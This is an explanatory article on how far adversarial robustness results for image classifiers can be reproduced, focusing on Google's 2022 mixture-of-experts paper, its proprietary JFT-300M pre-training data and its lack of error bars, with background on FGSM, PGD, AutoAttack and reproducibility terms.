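# Reproducibility of adversarial robustness results when pre-training data is proprietary and error bars are missing

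## What does it take to reproduce an adversarial robustness result?

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers measure it by attacking a model and reporting how accurate it remains. Reproducing that figure depends on what the original team releases (the trained model, the code, the data) and on how much the figure varies when someone repeats the work. Some papers from large companies rely on data that outsiders aren't allowed to use and report one number per model without error bars. A 2022 Google Research paper did both for mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only a few of many sub-networks.

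### What the score measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which altered a photograph by adding a pattern too faint to see. This changed the label given by GoogLeNet, an image classifier, from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the caption in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

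The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, the usual rule limits the change to each pixel value separately (an ℓ∞ constraint). An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by up to 8, about 3% of the full range. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, but a value of 3 can fall only to 0 because attackers clip the result to the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. Goodfellow and colleagues used a much smaller budget for their panda, an ε of 0.007, which matched the smallest step in the 8-bit encoding.

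Even that small budget leaves an enormous number of images to check. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, has 3,072 values. With 17 permitted settings for each value, the number of permitted images has about 3,780 digits.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a common definition of robustness as the worst-case loss within the budget:

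E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum taken over every x′ such that D(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, f is the model, D measures the distance between the original and the altered input, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. E is the average over inputs. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of inputs on which some permitted change causes an error. Robust accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. In practice, researchers report the share still correct under a stated attack and budget, which can differ from robust accuracy.

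Papers calculate attack success rate with different denominators, so it does not always equal 100% minus accuracy under attack. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers count an adversarial example only if the model classified the original correctly, while others do not require this. If a model has 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.8% under attack, the attack success rate is 47.5% among images the model first classified correctly, but 54.2% if every wrong answer in the whole test set counts. Without knowing which denominator a paper used, an outsider cannot tell whether a different rate reflects a failed reproduction or a different calculation.

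### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

Since nobody can try every permitted image, an attack has to search. The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would make the model's answer worse. It then moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

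x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Each shift is tiny, but thousands of them push the output the same way and add up. FGSM takes one step and stops. Its inventors designed it for speed rather than for finding the best attack, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It usually starts from a random point inside the budget, moves a short distance α in the direction of the gradient's sign, pulls any value that has strayed too far back to the edge of the budget, recomputes the gradient and goes again:

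xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where Π is the pulling back. The extra steps matter. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, scored one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The network was the same each time.

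Every attack gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an adversarial example proves that the model fails on that input, while a failed search may have missed an example that exists. Certified methods, which prove mathematically that no permitted change to an input alters the model's answer, give a lower bound. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) observe in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, that this lower bound is often far below the true value. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks of useful size.

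How loose the upper bound is depends on the network. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This has held up fairly well for their own network but not for other people's, as tests with AutoAttack have shown. AutoAttack is a fixed package of four attacks, designed to need no manual tuning, that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it whenever progress stalls; they maximise different losses. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. AutoAttack counts an image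 as lost if any of the four succeeds.

Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models whose outputs involve no randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, where it was 0.03 points higher. For 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy under the PGD version with the usual loss and 0.00% under the version with the other loss. Croce and Hein used a different model to show how such a gap can arise. When a network is extremely confident, its gradients become so small that the computer rounds them to zero, and a gradient attack can't use them to decide how to change the input. Dividing the network's outputs by a constant made the attack work again without changing any predictions.

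AutoAttack gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, but still only an upper bound. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defence is effective only if no attack gets past it. They argue that standard attacks with default settings are never sufficient. Evaluators also need adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence being tested.

### How robust models come about

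Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that are attacked afresh at each step. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of permitted changes δ. The inner part is the attack: find the change that hurts the current model most. The outer part is ordinary training: adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on those altered inputs. If the trainer could solve the inner part exactly, a small final loss would guarantee robustness. With PGD standing in for the exact solution, the guarantee becomes an empirical claim that a later attack can overturn. The choice of attack during training matters too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples and cut the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way at large budgets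 had no robustness against PGD.

Many models are also trained in two stages. Pre-training is long training on a large general dataset, and fine-tuning is shorter training on the target task that starts from the pre-trained parameters, or weights. Pre-training can affect robustness in ways that ordinary accuracy does not reveal. In Croce and Hein's tests, a CIFAR-10 network that Hendrycks and colleagues had pre-trained was 54.92% accurate under AutoAttack, against 44.04% for the network that Mądry and colleagues released, though the two scored 87.11% and 87.14% on unaltered images. The networks may differ in other respects, so pre-training may not account for the whole gap, but a reader who wants to know why the first is more robust will want to examine its pre-training.

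Both stages involve chance. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a run. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same network five times, the seeds determined the initial weights, which training examples went into each update, and which units were randomly switched off during training. Four runs had an error rate of 0.77% on unaltered test images, and the fifth had 0.83%.

### Four things an outsider can repeat

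An outsider who doubts a published robustness figure has four options, listed here from cheapest to dearest.

| What the outsider repeats | Weights | Code | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original scoring | Finished model | Original attack and its settings | Test set | Small |
| The scoring, with a new attack | Finished model | New attack | Test set | Small to moderate |
| The fine-tuning | Pre-trained model, before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning code and settings, attack | Target training set, test set | Large |
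| The pre-training | None | All training code and settings, attack | Pre-training set, target training set, test set | Largest |

Rerunning the original attack on the released weights checks whether the paper correctly reported the model's accuracy under that attack. An attack too weak to find the model's mistakes the first time will be too weak again, so a matching result is little evidence of true robustness. Small details can make even this check fail. Some papers score only part of the test set, and some round 8/255 down to 0.031. The released weights may also differ from those behind the published figure. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released has 87.14% accuracy on unaltered images, while the one in their paper has 87.3%.

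Running a new attack on the same weights tests a robustness claim directly. If accuracy falls, the original figure was too high, and anyone can confirm this by running the new adversarial examples through the model. If accuracy holds, the claim gains support in proportion to how hard the attacker tried. The claim must be specific enough to be proved wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the example of 90% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 against an attacker with complete knowledge of the model (full white-box access). The paper also recommends releasing source code and a trained model as perhaps the most useful way to make a claim testable. Only four of the defences it examined came with complete code at the time.

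When Croce and Hein could not get a model's weights, they retrained it from the original code. This was a sensible way to include more models, but a lower score for one of those retrained models could come from either the stronger attack or the different training run.

Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds shows whether the recipe works more than once. To do this, an outsider needs the pre-trained weights from before fine-tuning, which a company may withhold even when it publishes the finished model. If several seeds give similar scores, the published score did not depend on a lucky fine-tuning seed. But all the repeated models start from the same pre-training run, so any luck in that run affects them all.

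Testing the whole method requires repeating the pre-training, which greatly increases the compute needed. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that each attack step during training adds one forward and one backward pass through the network. With ten steps, each update therefore takes about eleven times the usual compute. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, a hundred rounds of this training take some 55 million passes in each direction. Scoring the 10,000 test images with twenty-step PGD takes 200,000. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 models on this small dataset, using more than ten thousand GPU hours, or over thirty per model. Even with public data, they found some of the leading techniques difficult to reproduce exactly. Pre-training on a large general dataset takes far more compute, and outsiders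 cannot repeat it exactly if the data is proprietary, meaning that its holder does not let them use it.

### Reproduction, replication and stated precision

Researchers disagree on what to call these efforts, and *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls the range of terms "bewildering". The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that each gather their own data. ACM, the computing society, awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. Under its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), an independent group has "reproduced" a result if it used the authors' own materials and "replicated" it if it developed its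 own. ACM previously used the two words the other way round, so a badge issued before mid-May 2020 means the opposite of a later one. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre (2020) ask for similar results from the same code and data "(when available)", which allows for papers whose data stays closed.

Roughly, reproduction means getting the same result from the same data and method, and replication means getting it again with new data or a new implementation. Rescoring the released weights is reproduction, and so is repeating either stage of training with the original materials. Pre-training on a substitute dataset would be replication. Running a new attack on released weights doesn't fit neatly into either category, since the model is the original and only the attack used to measure its robustness is new.

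Both of ACM's definitions require the second team to obtain the measurement "with stated precision". A robustness figure without an error bar, a stated range around the score, has no stated precision. If one team publishes 44.6% and another repeats the fine-tuning with a new seed and gets 44.0%, the second team cannot tell from the original paper whether it has reproduced the result.

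## What did the mixture-of-experts paper claim, and which parts can an outsider check?

Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues at Google Research asked in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) whether a network becomes more robust when it gains parameters but does no more computation. They concluded that it does, based on a theorem about a simplified model and experiments on image classifiers. Outsiders can check the theorem from the text but can't retest the classifiers, because Google has not released them.

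### More parameters for the same computation

Larger networks tend to be more robust, but they also cost more to run. A 2021 theorem by Bubeck and Sellke suggests that the number of parameters might matter by itself. It concerns the Lipschitz constant, which is the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small constant means that a small perturbation can't move the output far. Bubeck and Sellke proved that a function with P parameters that memorises N training examples, each with D values, has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

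√( N · D / P )

Quadrupling the parameters therefore halves the minimum. The theorem does not guarantee that a larger network will get near that minimum, and its formula does not include computation.

A sparse mixture of experts adds parameters without adding much computation. A small layer called the router scores sub-networks called experts for each input, and the model runs only the top few, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters on every input. Google Research's *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* introduced V-MoE, a version for images. V-MoE cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and routes every token separately. If the router picks two experts out of 32, the model stores the parameters of all 32 but runs only two for that token.

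One could also expect mixtures to be less robust, because the router makes abrupt choices. A tiny change to an image can send a token to a different expert, and the output may jump if the two experts have learned very different functions. Puigcerver and colleagues say it was not clear in advance whether mixtures would be more or less robust.

### What the theorem covers

The mathematical part of the paper starts with a smooth mixture, in which every expert runs and the router's probabilities pᵢ weight their outputs:

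f(x) = p₁(x) · f₁(x) + … + p_E(x) · f_E(x)

Here E is the number of experts. Puigcerver and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant of this mixture is no larger than the sum of two quantities: the largest constant of any single expert, and a term for how much the output changes when the routing changes. With two experts that the router weights equally, the routing term is

¼ · | f₁(x) − f₂(x) | · ‖ s₁ − s₂ ‖

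where s₁ and s₂ are the router's parameters for the two experts. The term is zero if the experts agree at that point and large if they disagree strongly.

The main theorem then sets the router aside. It assumes that someone has assigned each training example to an expert beforehand, and that each expert is a linear function fitted by least squares. The Lipschitz constant of a linear function is the length of its weight vector, ‖w‖. If the examples given to different experts lie in orthogonal subspaces (at right angles to one another), the dense model's weights w and the experts' weights wᵢ satisfy

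‖w‖ ≥ √( ‖w₁‖² + … + ‖w_E‖² )

If there are E experts and their weight vectors all have the same length, each expert's constant is at most 1/√E times the dense model's, or about 18% of it for 32 experts.

A small example shows where the factor comes from. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with target 1. A dense linear model fits both with weights (1, 1), which have length √2. Two experts with one example each need only the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), which each have length 1. The ratio is 1/√2, as the theorem predicts for E = 2.

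The advantage disappears when the data are arranged differently, as in Puigcerver and colleagues' example of opposite inputs with the same target. With inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and a target of 1 for both, the best dense model has weights of zero, so its Lipschitz constant is zero, while each expert again has a constant of 1. But the dense model outputs 0 for both examples, and a small Lipschitz constant is only useful in a model that fits the data. The full theorem has two correction terms for data that are not quite orthogonal, and the guaranteed advantage shrinks as those terms grow.

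An outsider can check all of this with pencil and paper, and a careful reader will find a small error. An appendix gives a second theorem, for data that need not be close to orthogonal, and concludes that the experts' constants are smaller "by a factor γ". The inequality it proves compares squared lengths, so the factor for the constants themselves is √γ. Nothing else in the paper depends on this factor.

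The theorem is only weak evidence about the trained networks, however, because V-MoE's experts are not linear, its router learns during training, and its routing is abrupt rather than smooth or fixed. The theorem shows that a mixture can have an advantage under favourable conditions, but the experiments are needed to establish whether real mixtures have one.

### The experiments

The team compared V-MoE-B/32 with ViT-B/32, a dense vision transformer with the same 12-layer backbone. In these names, "B" means the base size and "32" is the width of a patch in pixels. V-MoE replaces every second feedforward layer with 32 experts and uses two of them per token. The team also trained a larger dense model, ViT-B++/32, to roughly match V-MoE's accuracy.

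The team pre-trained its models for seven passes over JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million labelled images, then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes. In separate runs, the team fine-tuned ViT-B/32 and V-MoE-B/32 adversarially, attacking each training image with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255.

JFT images can have several correct labels, so the measure there is the false discovery rate: the share of images for which the model's top label is not one of the correct ones. On ImageNet it is the ordinary error rate. The paper gives these figures for unaltered images:

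| | ViT-B/32 | V-MoE-B/32 | ViT-B++/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 102.1 million | 980.6 million | 193.6 million |
| Computation per image (billions of operations, GFLOPs) | 8.9 | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| False discovery rate on JFT-300M | 60.7% | 56.5% | 57.1% |
| ImageNet error, ordinary fine-tuning | 19.3% | 17.8% | 17.2% |
| ImageNet error, adversarial fine-tuning | 51.7% | 49.8% | not given |

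The 51.7% and 49.8% in the last row are error rates on ordinary photographs, not under attack, measured after adversarial fine-tuning. The fine-tuning lowered each model's accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 32 percentage points.

The team attacked the models with 40 steps of PGD at a range of budgets, starting from the original image and using steps of one fortieth of the budget. With steps that small, a pixel value reaches the edge of the budget only if all 40 steps push it in the same direction, which makes this a fairly weak version of PGD. The team therefore repeated the test with 100 steps of AutoPGD, the variant with automatic step sizes that Croce and Hein built into AutoAttack. At a budget of 10⁻³, the false discovery rate of ViT-B/32 on JFT was 0.607 without an attack, 0.744 under PGD and 0.757 under AutoPGD. Puigcerver and colleagues report that AutoPGD was slightly more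 effective on all the models and did not change their ranking.

The text gives only those two scores under attack, both for the dense model. The main empirical result, the comparison between V-MoE and ViT, appears only as curves of error against attack budget, without intervals. V-MoE has lower error than ViT-B/32 over a wide range of budgets, with and without adversarial fine-tuning, and roughly matches ViT-B++/32, which needs much more compute. Readers have to estimate the gap between V-MoE and ViT at a given budget, such as 4/255, from the plot.

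V-MoE's error on unaltered ImageNet images is also 1.5 points lower after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.9 points lower after adversarial fine-tuning. It may therefore remain more accurate under attack even if it loses accuracy just as quickly as the other model. Puigcerver and colleagues describe the two models as following the same trend.

The abstract says that mixtures are more robust than "dense models with the same computational cost", but V-MoE-B/32 needs 39% more computation per image than ViT-B/32, and ViT-B++/32 needs 44% more than V-MoE-B/32. The paper tests no dense model between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B++/32, though the team's released code defines one, B+, with 15 layers. If computation grows with the number of layers times the square of their width, B+ would need about 13 GFLOPs, close to V-MoE-B/32's 12.4, and would have made the comparison fairer.

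The series of V-MoE models with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 experts is a cleaner test of whether extra parameters improve robustness. All of them use two experts per token, so the computation hardly changes (12.1 to 12.4 GFLOPs) while the parameters grow from 130.5 million to 980.6 million. On JFT, robustness improved up to 16 experts. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, every model with more than two experts had roughly the same accuracy under attack. The evidence that extra parameters improve robustness therefore comes mostly from JFT, which outsiders cannot use.

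The curves for 16 and 32 experts on JFT overlap, and Puigcerver and colleagues attribute any difference between them to "noise in the training and fine-tuning process". That is a reasonable guess, but they did not report how large this noise is, so a reader can't tell which of the other gaps in the series exceed it.

The team also found that as the attack budget grew, the router sent a significant share of tokens to different experts. In the first mixture layer, AutoPGD changed up to about half of the selection, compared with about a fifth under PGD, measured by the overlap between the sets of experts chosen before and after the attack. V-MoE still kept its lead, and the team hypothesizes that this is because experts give similar outputs for tokens near the boundary between them. The team also tried attacking the extra training losses that spread tokens evenly over the experts, to see whether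 an attacker could overload some experts, and found no significant benefit to the attacker.

### What the team said about data and error bars

NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, had authors complete a reproducibility checklist. One question was whether the paper included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce its main results. The answer was no: "The pre-training data is proprietary and cannot be publicly shared." Another was whether it reported error bars, for example across random seeds. The answer was again no: "We notice fairly stable adversarial accuracy metrics across different settings." This refers to different settings rather than repeated runs, so it doesn't show how much another seed would change the scores.

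According to Appendix B, the team could not release the models either, because they had been pre-trained on JFT. The appendix says the code for all the models is in a public repository, but a checklist answer says part of the code is proprietary. A text copy of the repository on uithub includes a folder for this paper, with a PGD attack, tests and configuration files. The README there confirms that neither the JFT model nor the version fine-tuned on ImageNet is public.

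The repository's main page on GitHub lists other mixtures that Google did release, including small V-MoE models trained on ImageNet and a V-MoE-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger public collection. According to the sample attack configuration, which uses the B/16 model after fine-tuning on ImageNet, the results will not match the paper's. This model differs substantially from the paper's, with 8 experts per mixture layer instead of 32, patches half as wide (and so four times as many tokens per image), and different pre-training data. Dense vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k are also public, according to a copy of their README on Ecosyste.ms. An outsider could attack one mixture and one dense model, but would first have to establish that Google trained the two comparably.

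The code is useful even without the models because it contains details that the paper leaves out or gives differently:

- **The two-expert model.** A comment explains that one of the usual balancing losses can break down numerically when there are only two experts, so the code substitutes another. The two-expert model is the exception in the ImageNet series, and it differs from the others in its training loss as well as in its size.
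- **Fine-tuning batch size.** The paper gives 4,096 images per step, while the default in the code is 1,024. Over 10,000 steps, that is the difference between about 32 passes over ImageNet and about 8. The team may have overridden the default, but an outsider repeating the fine-tuning would have to ask.
- **The scale of the budget.** The code stores pixel values between −1 and +1, where one 8-bit step is about 0.0078. If the budget of 10⁻³ is on that scale, it is about an eighth of a step. On a 0-to-1 scale it would be about a quarter. Anyone comparing scores needs to know which.

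### Which claims an outsider can check

The claims differ in what a check would require.

| Claim | What a check requires | Can an outsider do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear experts can have a Lipschitz constant smaller by 1/√E | The proofs | Yes |
| V-MoE has 9.6 times the parameters of ViT-B/32 for 1.4 times the computation | The architecture and code | Yes |
| V-MoE has lower ImageNet error under attack; attacks change its routing | The fine-tuned models and ImageNet | No, Google has not released the models |
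| The lead comes from the architecture and not from a lucky training run | Repeated pre-training on JFT-300M, then fine-tuning | No |
| More experts bring more robustness on JFT, up to 16 | The pre-trained models and labelled JFT images | No, and the models alone would not be enough |

An outsider can check the figures on size and compute because they do not depend on what the networks have learned. Anyone can build V-MoE-B/32 with random weights and count its parameters and operations. The paper's figure of 56.1 billion GFLOPs for pre-training ViT-B/32 also holds up. Pre-training used 517,859 steps of 4,096 images, or about 2.1 billion images. Each image takes 8.9 GFLOPs, and tripling that to allow for the backward pass gives a total of about 57 billion GFLOPs.

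Releasing the fine-tuned models would let outsiders test the ImageNet claims, since ImageNet is available to anyone who registers. They could recompute the curves to get exact values, run the rest of AutoAttack, and design attacks aimed at the router. They could also test the team's explanation for V-MoE's stability by forcing a token through its second-choice expert and comparing the outputs. These tests would not show whether a V-MoE trained from a different seed would keep the same lead.

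An outsider could not check the JFT results even with every model in the paper, because computing the false discovery rate requires JFT's proprietary images and labels. These results include both of the scores under attack given in the text and the best evidence that more experts help.

### Later tests on public data

Several groups have since studied the robustness of mixtures, and their results are less favourable to ordinary adversarial training than those in the 2022 paper. *Robust Mixture of Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that ordinary adversarial training fails for convolutional networks with sparse experts. It proposes an alternative, AdvMoE, which handles the robustness of the router and of the experts separately. The reported gain in robustness over dense networks is 1% to 4%, with less than half the computation per image. This supports the idea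 that a mixture can be more robust than a dense network for the same amount of computation, but only with specialised training. Google's V-MoE remained more robust than dense networks with ordinary adversarial training. This could be because of its pre-training on JFT or its transformer architecture, but an outsider cannot repeat the JFT pre-training to find out.

*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) also finds that ordinary adversarial training leaves the robust accuracy of mixtures too low, and that the experts are notably more vulnerable than the router. The second finding fits the Google team's results, in which V-MoE outperformed the dense model even when attacks changed much of its routing.

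The 2022 attacks may have missed weaknesses in V-MoE's routing. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, presented at ICLR 2026, argues that existing attacks often treat a mixture as a single block and so overlook weaknesses in its parts. It introduces attacks on the router alone and on the router and experts together. The Google team's PGD and AutoPGD attacks maximised the classification loss of the whole model, and their one router-specific test targeted the balancing losses rather than the choice of expert. An attack designed for V-MoE's routing might narrow or remove its lead. The video paper also reports that adversarial training against the joint attack makes mixtures more robust while using over 60% less computation than dense models, so stronger attacks do not necessarily rule out using mixtures.

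*Robust Experts* (2025) is probably the later experiment closest in design. It puts sparse expert layers into ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, and attacks them with PGD and AutoPGD. It uses CIFAR-100, which has only 50,000 small training images, so neither a positive nor a negative result would establish how a vision transformer pre-trained on 300 million images behaves under attack. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) is even less similar, because it combines whole pre-trained models, one for urban scenes and one for highways.

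None of these papers tests the 2022 claim directly. A direct test would pre-train ViT-B/32 and V-MoE-B/32 on the same public dataset, several times each, and attack them at the same budgets. A well-equipped laboratory could manage the computation. On the 32 TPUv3 cores (Google's AI chips) that the team used, one pre-training run took about 21 hours for ViT-B/32 and 41 hours for V-MoE-B/32.

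## What is lost when the pre-training data cannot be released?

Pre-training ViT-B/32 and V-MoE-B/32 five times each would take about 13 days on the chips the Google team used. Only Google can do this, because nobody else has JFT-300M. Without the data, outsiders can't measure how much scores vary by chance between pre-training runs, or tell whether a model's robustness comes from its architecture or its data. They also can't check whether the test images were in the training set, or train on part of the data to see which part matters.

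### What outsiders know about the private datasets

*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) describes JFT-300M as closely related to the data behind Google's image search. An algorithm labelled the images using signals from web pages, the links between them and user feedback. About 20% of the labels are wrong, and the algorithm sometimes confuses tortoises with tortoiseshell glasses. The categories also vary greatly in size, with more than two million images of flowers but only 131 of train conductors. Over 3,000 categories have fewer than 100 images each.

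Three other private datasets are common in work on large vision models. The figures for them come from Google and OpenAI papers that presented models trained on them.

| Dataset | Holder | Size | Source of labels or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFT-300M | Google | 300 million images, 375 million labels, 18,291 categories | Automatic labelling from web signals and user feedback |
| JFT-3B | Google | Nearly 3 billion images, about 30,000 categories | Semi-automatic labelling |
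| WebLI | Google | About 10 billion images, with text in 109 languages | Text accompanying the images on the web, and text read from the images |
| OpenAI's image-text set | OpenAI | 400 million image-text pairs | Text accompanying the images on the web, gathered with 500,000 search terms |

Outside researchers cannot download any of the four. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a survey book, complains that only Google really knows what is in JFT, because it never published a datasheet (a standard document on how a dataset was collected and what it contains). The complaint is fair, because the many counts that Sun and colleagues published don't show, for example, which websites the images come from or how many are drawings.

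### Luck in pre-training

If luck in pre-training and luck in fine-tuning are independent, the standard deviation of a model's score across complete training runs is

√( σ_pre² + σ_fine² )

where σ_pre is the standard deviation due to the pre-training seed and σ_fine is the one due to the fine-tuning seed. Repeating the fine-tuning gives an outsider an estimate of σ_fine but not of σ_pre.

Suppose, for illustration, that σ_pre is 0.8 percentage points and σ_fine is 0.3. The standard deviation of the difference between two such models is then about 1.2 points, but an outsider who repeats only the fine-tuning would estimate it at about 0.4. A one-point lead would then look like more than two standard deviations when it is less than one.

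The data holder may not know σ_pre either. When Sun and colleagues trained a network on JFT-300M in 2017, four passes over the data took two months on 50 GPUs, which left little time for repeat runs.

### Data or architecture?

Companies often introduce a new architecture together with a new private dataset, so a gain in robustness could come from either. CLIP, OpenAI's model that learns to match images with captions, is the best-studied case. CLIP's gain is in robustness to natural distribution shift, meaning ordinary differences between training and test images, with no attacker involved. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP loses about 6.

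Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution (what kinds of images it contains), the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and CLIP's training loss. Their measure was effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β( acc₁(f) )

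Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on ImageNet, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test set, and β gives the accuracy that ImageNet-trained models with the same acc₁ typically reach on the shifted set. Comparing against β avoids crediting a model with robustness just because it is more accurate overall.

OpenAI's images were not available, so Fang and colleagues used public data. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images and trained the same image network on them twice, once with the text and once with ordinary class labels. The two versions were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. The team then trained a classifier on the images of YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr pictures, using almost no language. It had 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP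 model trained on the same pictures with their captions. The classifier's effective robustness was similar to the CLIP model's and higher than that of models trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

OpenAI's captions could still have some property that Flickr's lack. The team could test this only indirectly, by starting its own training from OpenAI's released text encoder. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

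Other differences between OpenAI's data and public data remain unexplained, and only OpenAI can search its images for the reasons. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists scores for two CLIP models with the same architecture, one trained on OpenAI's set and the other on LAION-400M, a public set of similar size. Their ImageNet accuracy is almost the same (63.4% and 62.9%). On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that an earlier network got wrong, OpenAI's model scores 31.4% and the LAION model 21.6%. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white drawings, the LAION model leads by 49.4% to 42.3%. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) also notes that OpenAI's CLIP tends to do well on ImageNet-A and that its training set is private.

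These results may not carry over to adversarial attacks. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found that adversarial training made models more robust to attacks but less robust on most of the naturally shifted test sets.

The most direct evidence on attacks comes from Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. This Google team took vision transformers and ResNets that colleagues had pre-trained on three datasets of increasing size, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, and attacked them with eight steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255. One pairing involved ViT-B/32, the architecture that later served as the dense baseline in the mixture-of-experts paper:

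| Pre-training data | ViT-B/32, unaltered | ViT-B/32, attacked | ResNet-50x3, unaltered | ResNet-50x3, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1.3 million images) | 73.0% | 17.2% | 80.6% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet-21k (12.8 million) | 81.1% | 15.9% | 84.4% | 13.0% |
| JFT-300M (300 million) | 81.2% | 9.5% | 83.9% | 13.4% |

The transformer is far more robust than the ResNet after pre-training on ImageNet but less robust after pre-training on JFT. The transformer's accuracy on unaltered images rises by eight points between the first row and the last, while its accuracy under attack falls by almost half. Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that larger pre-training sets improve adversarial robustness. Pre-training on JFT instead of ImageNet did make all four ResNets and both large transformers more robust, but it made both base-size transformers less robust.

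Each row reports one saved model, and its scores come from 1,000 test images, so each score has a standard error of about one point. The transformer's 3.9-point deficit on JFT is probably more than sampling error, but it could still be partly due to luck in pre-training. Outsiders could repeat the ImageNet row with new seeds, but they can't repeat the JFT row without the data.

In the mixture-of-experts paper, Google pre-trained both V-MoE and ViT-B/32 on JFT, so different data can't explain the robustness gap between them. But if pre-training on JFT makes ViT-B/32 less robust but not V-MoE, the gap could be much smaller with another dataset.

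Other work shows that researchers can wrongly credit an architecture for robustness. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) argues that such comparisons used different training data, model sizes and training methods. It found that transformers were no more robust to adversarial attacks when both architectures had the same training setup. Researchers can make this correction only if they can retrain the models. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that pre-training on unaltered images did not make transformers more robust, which fits the base-size results above better than the large ones.

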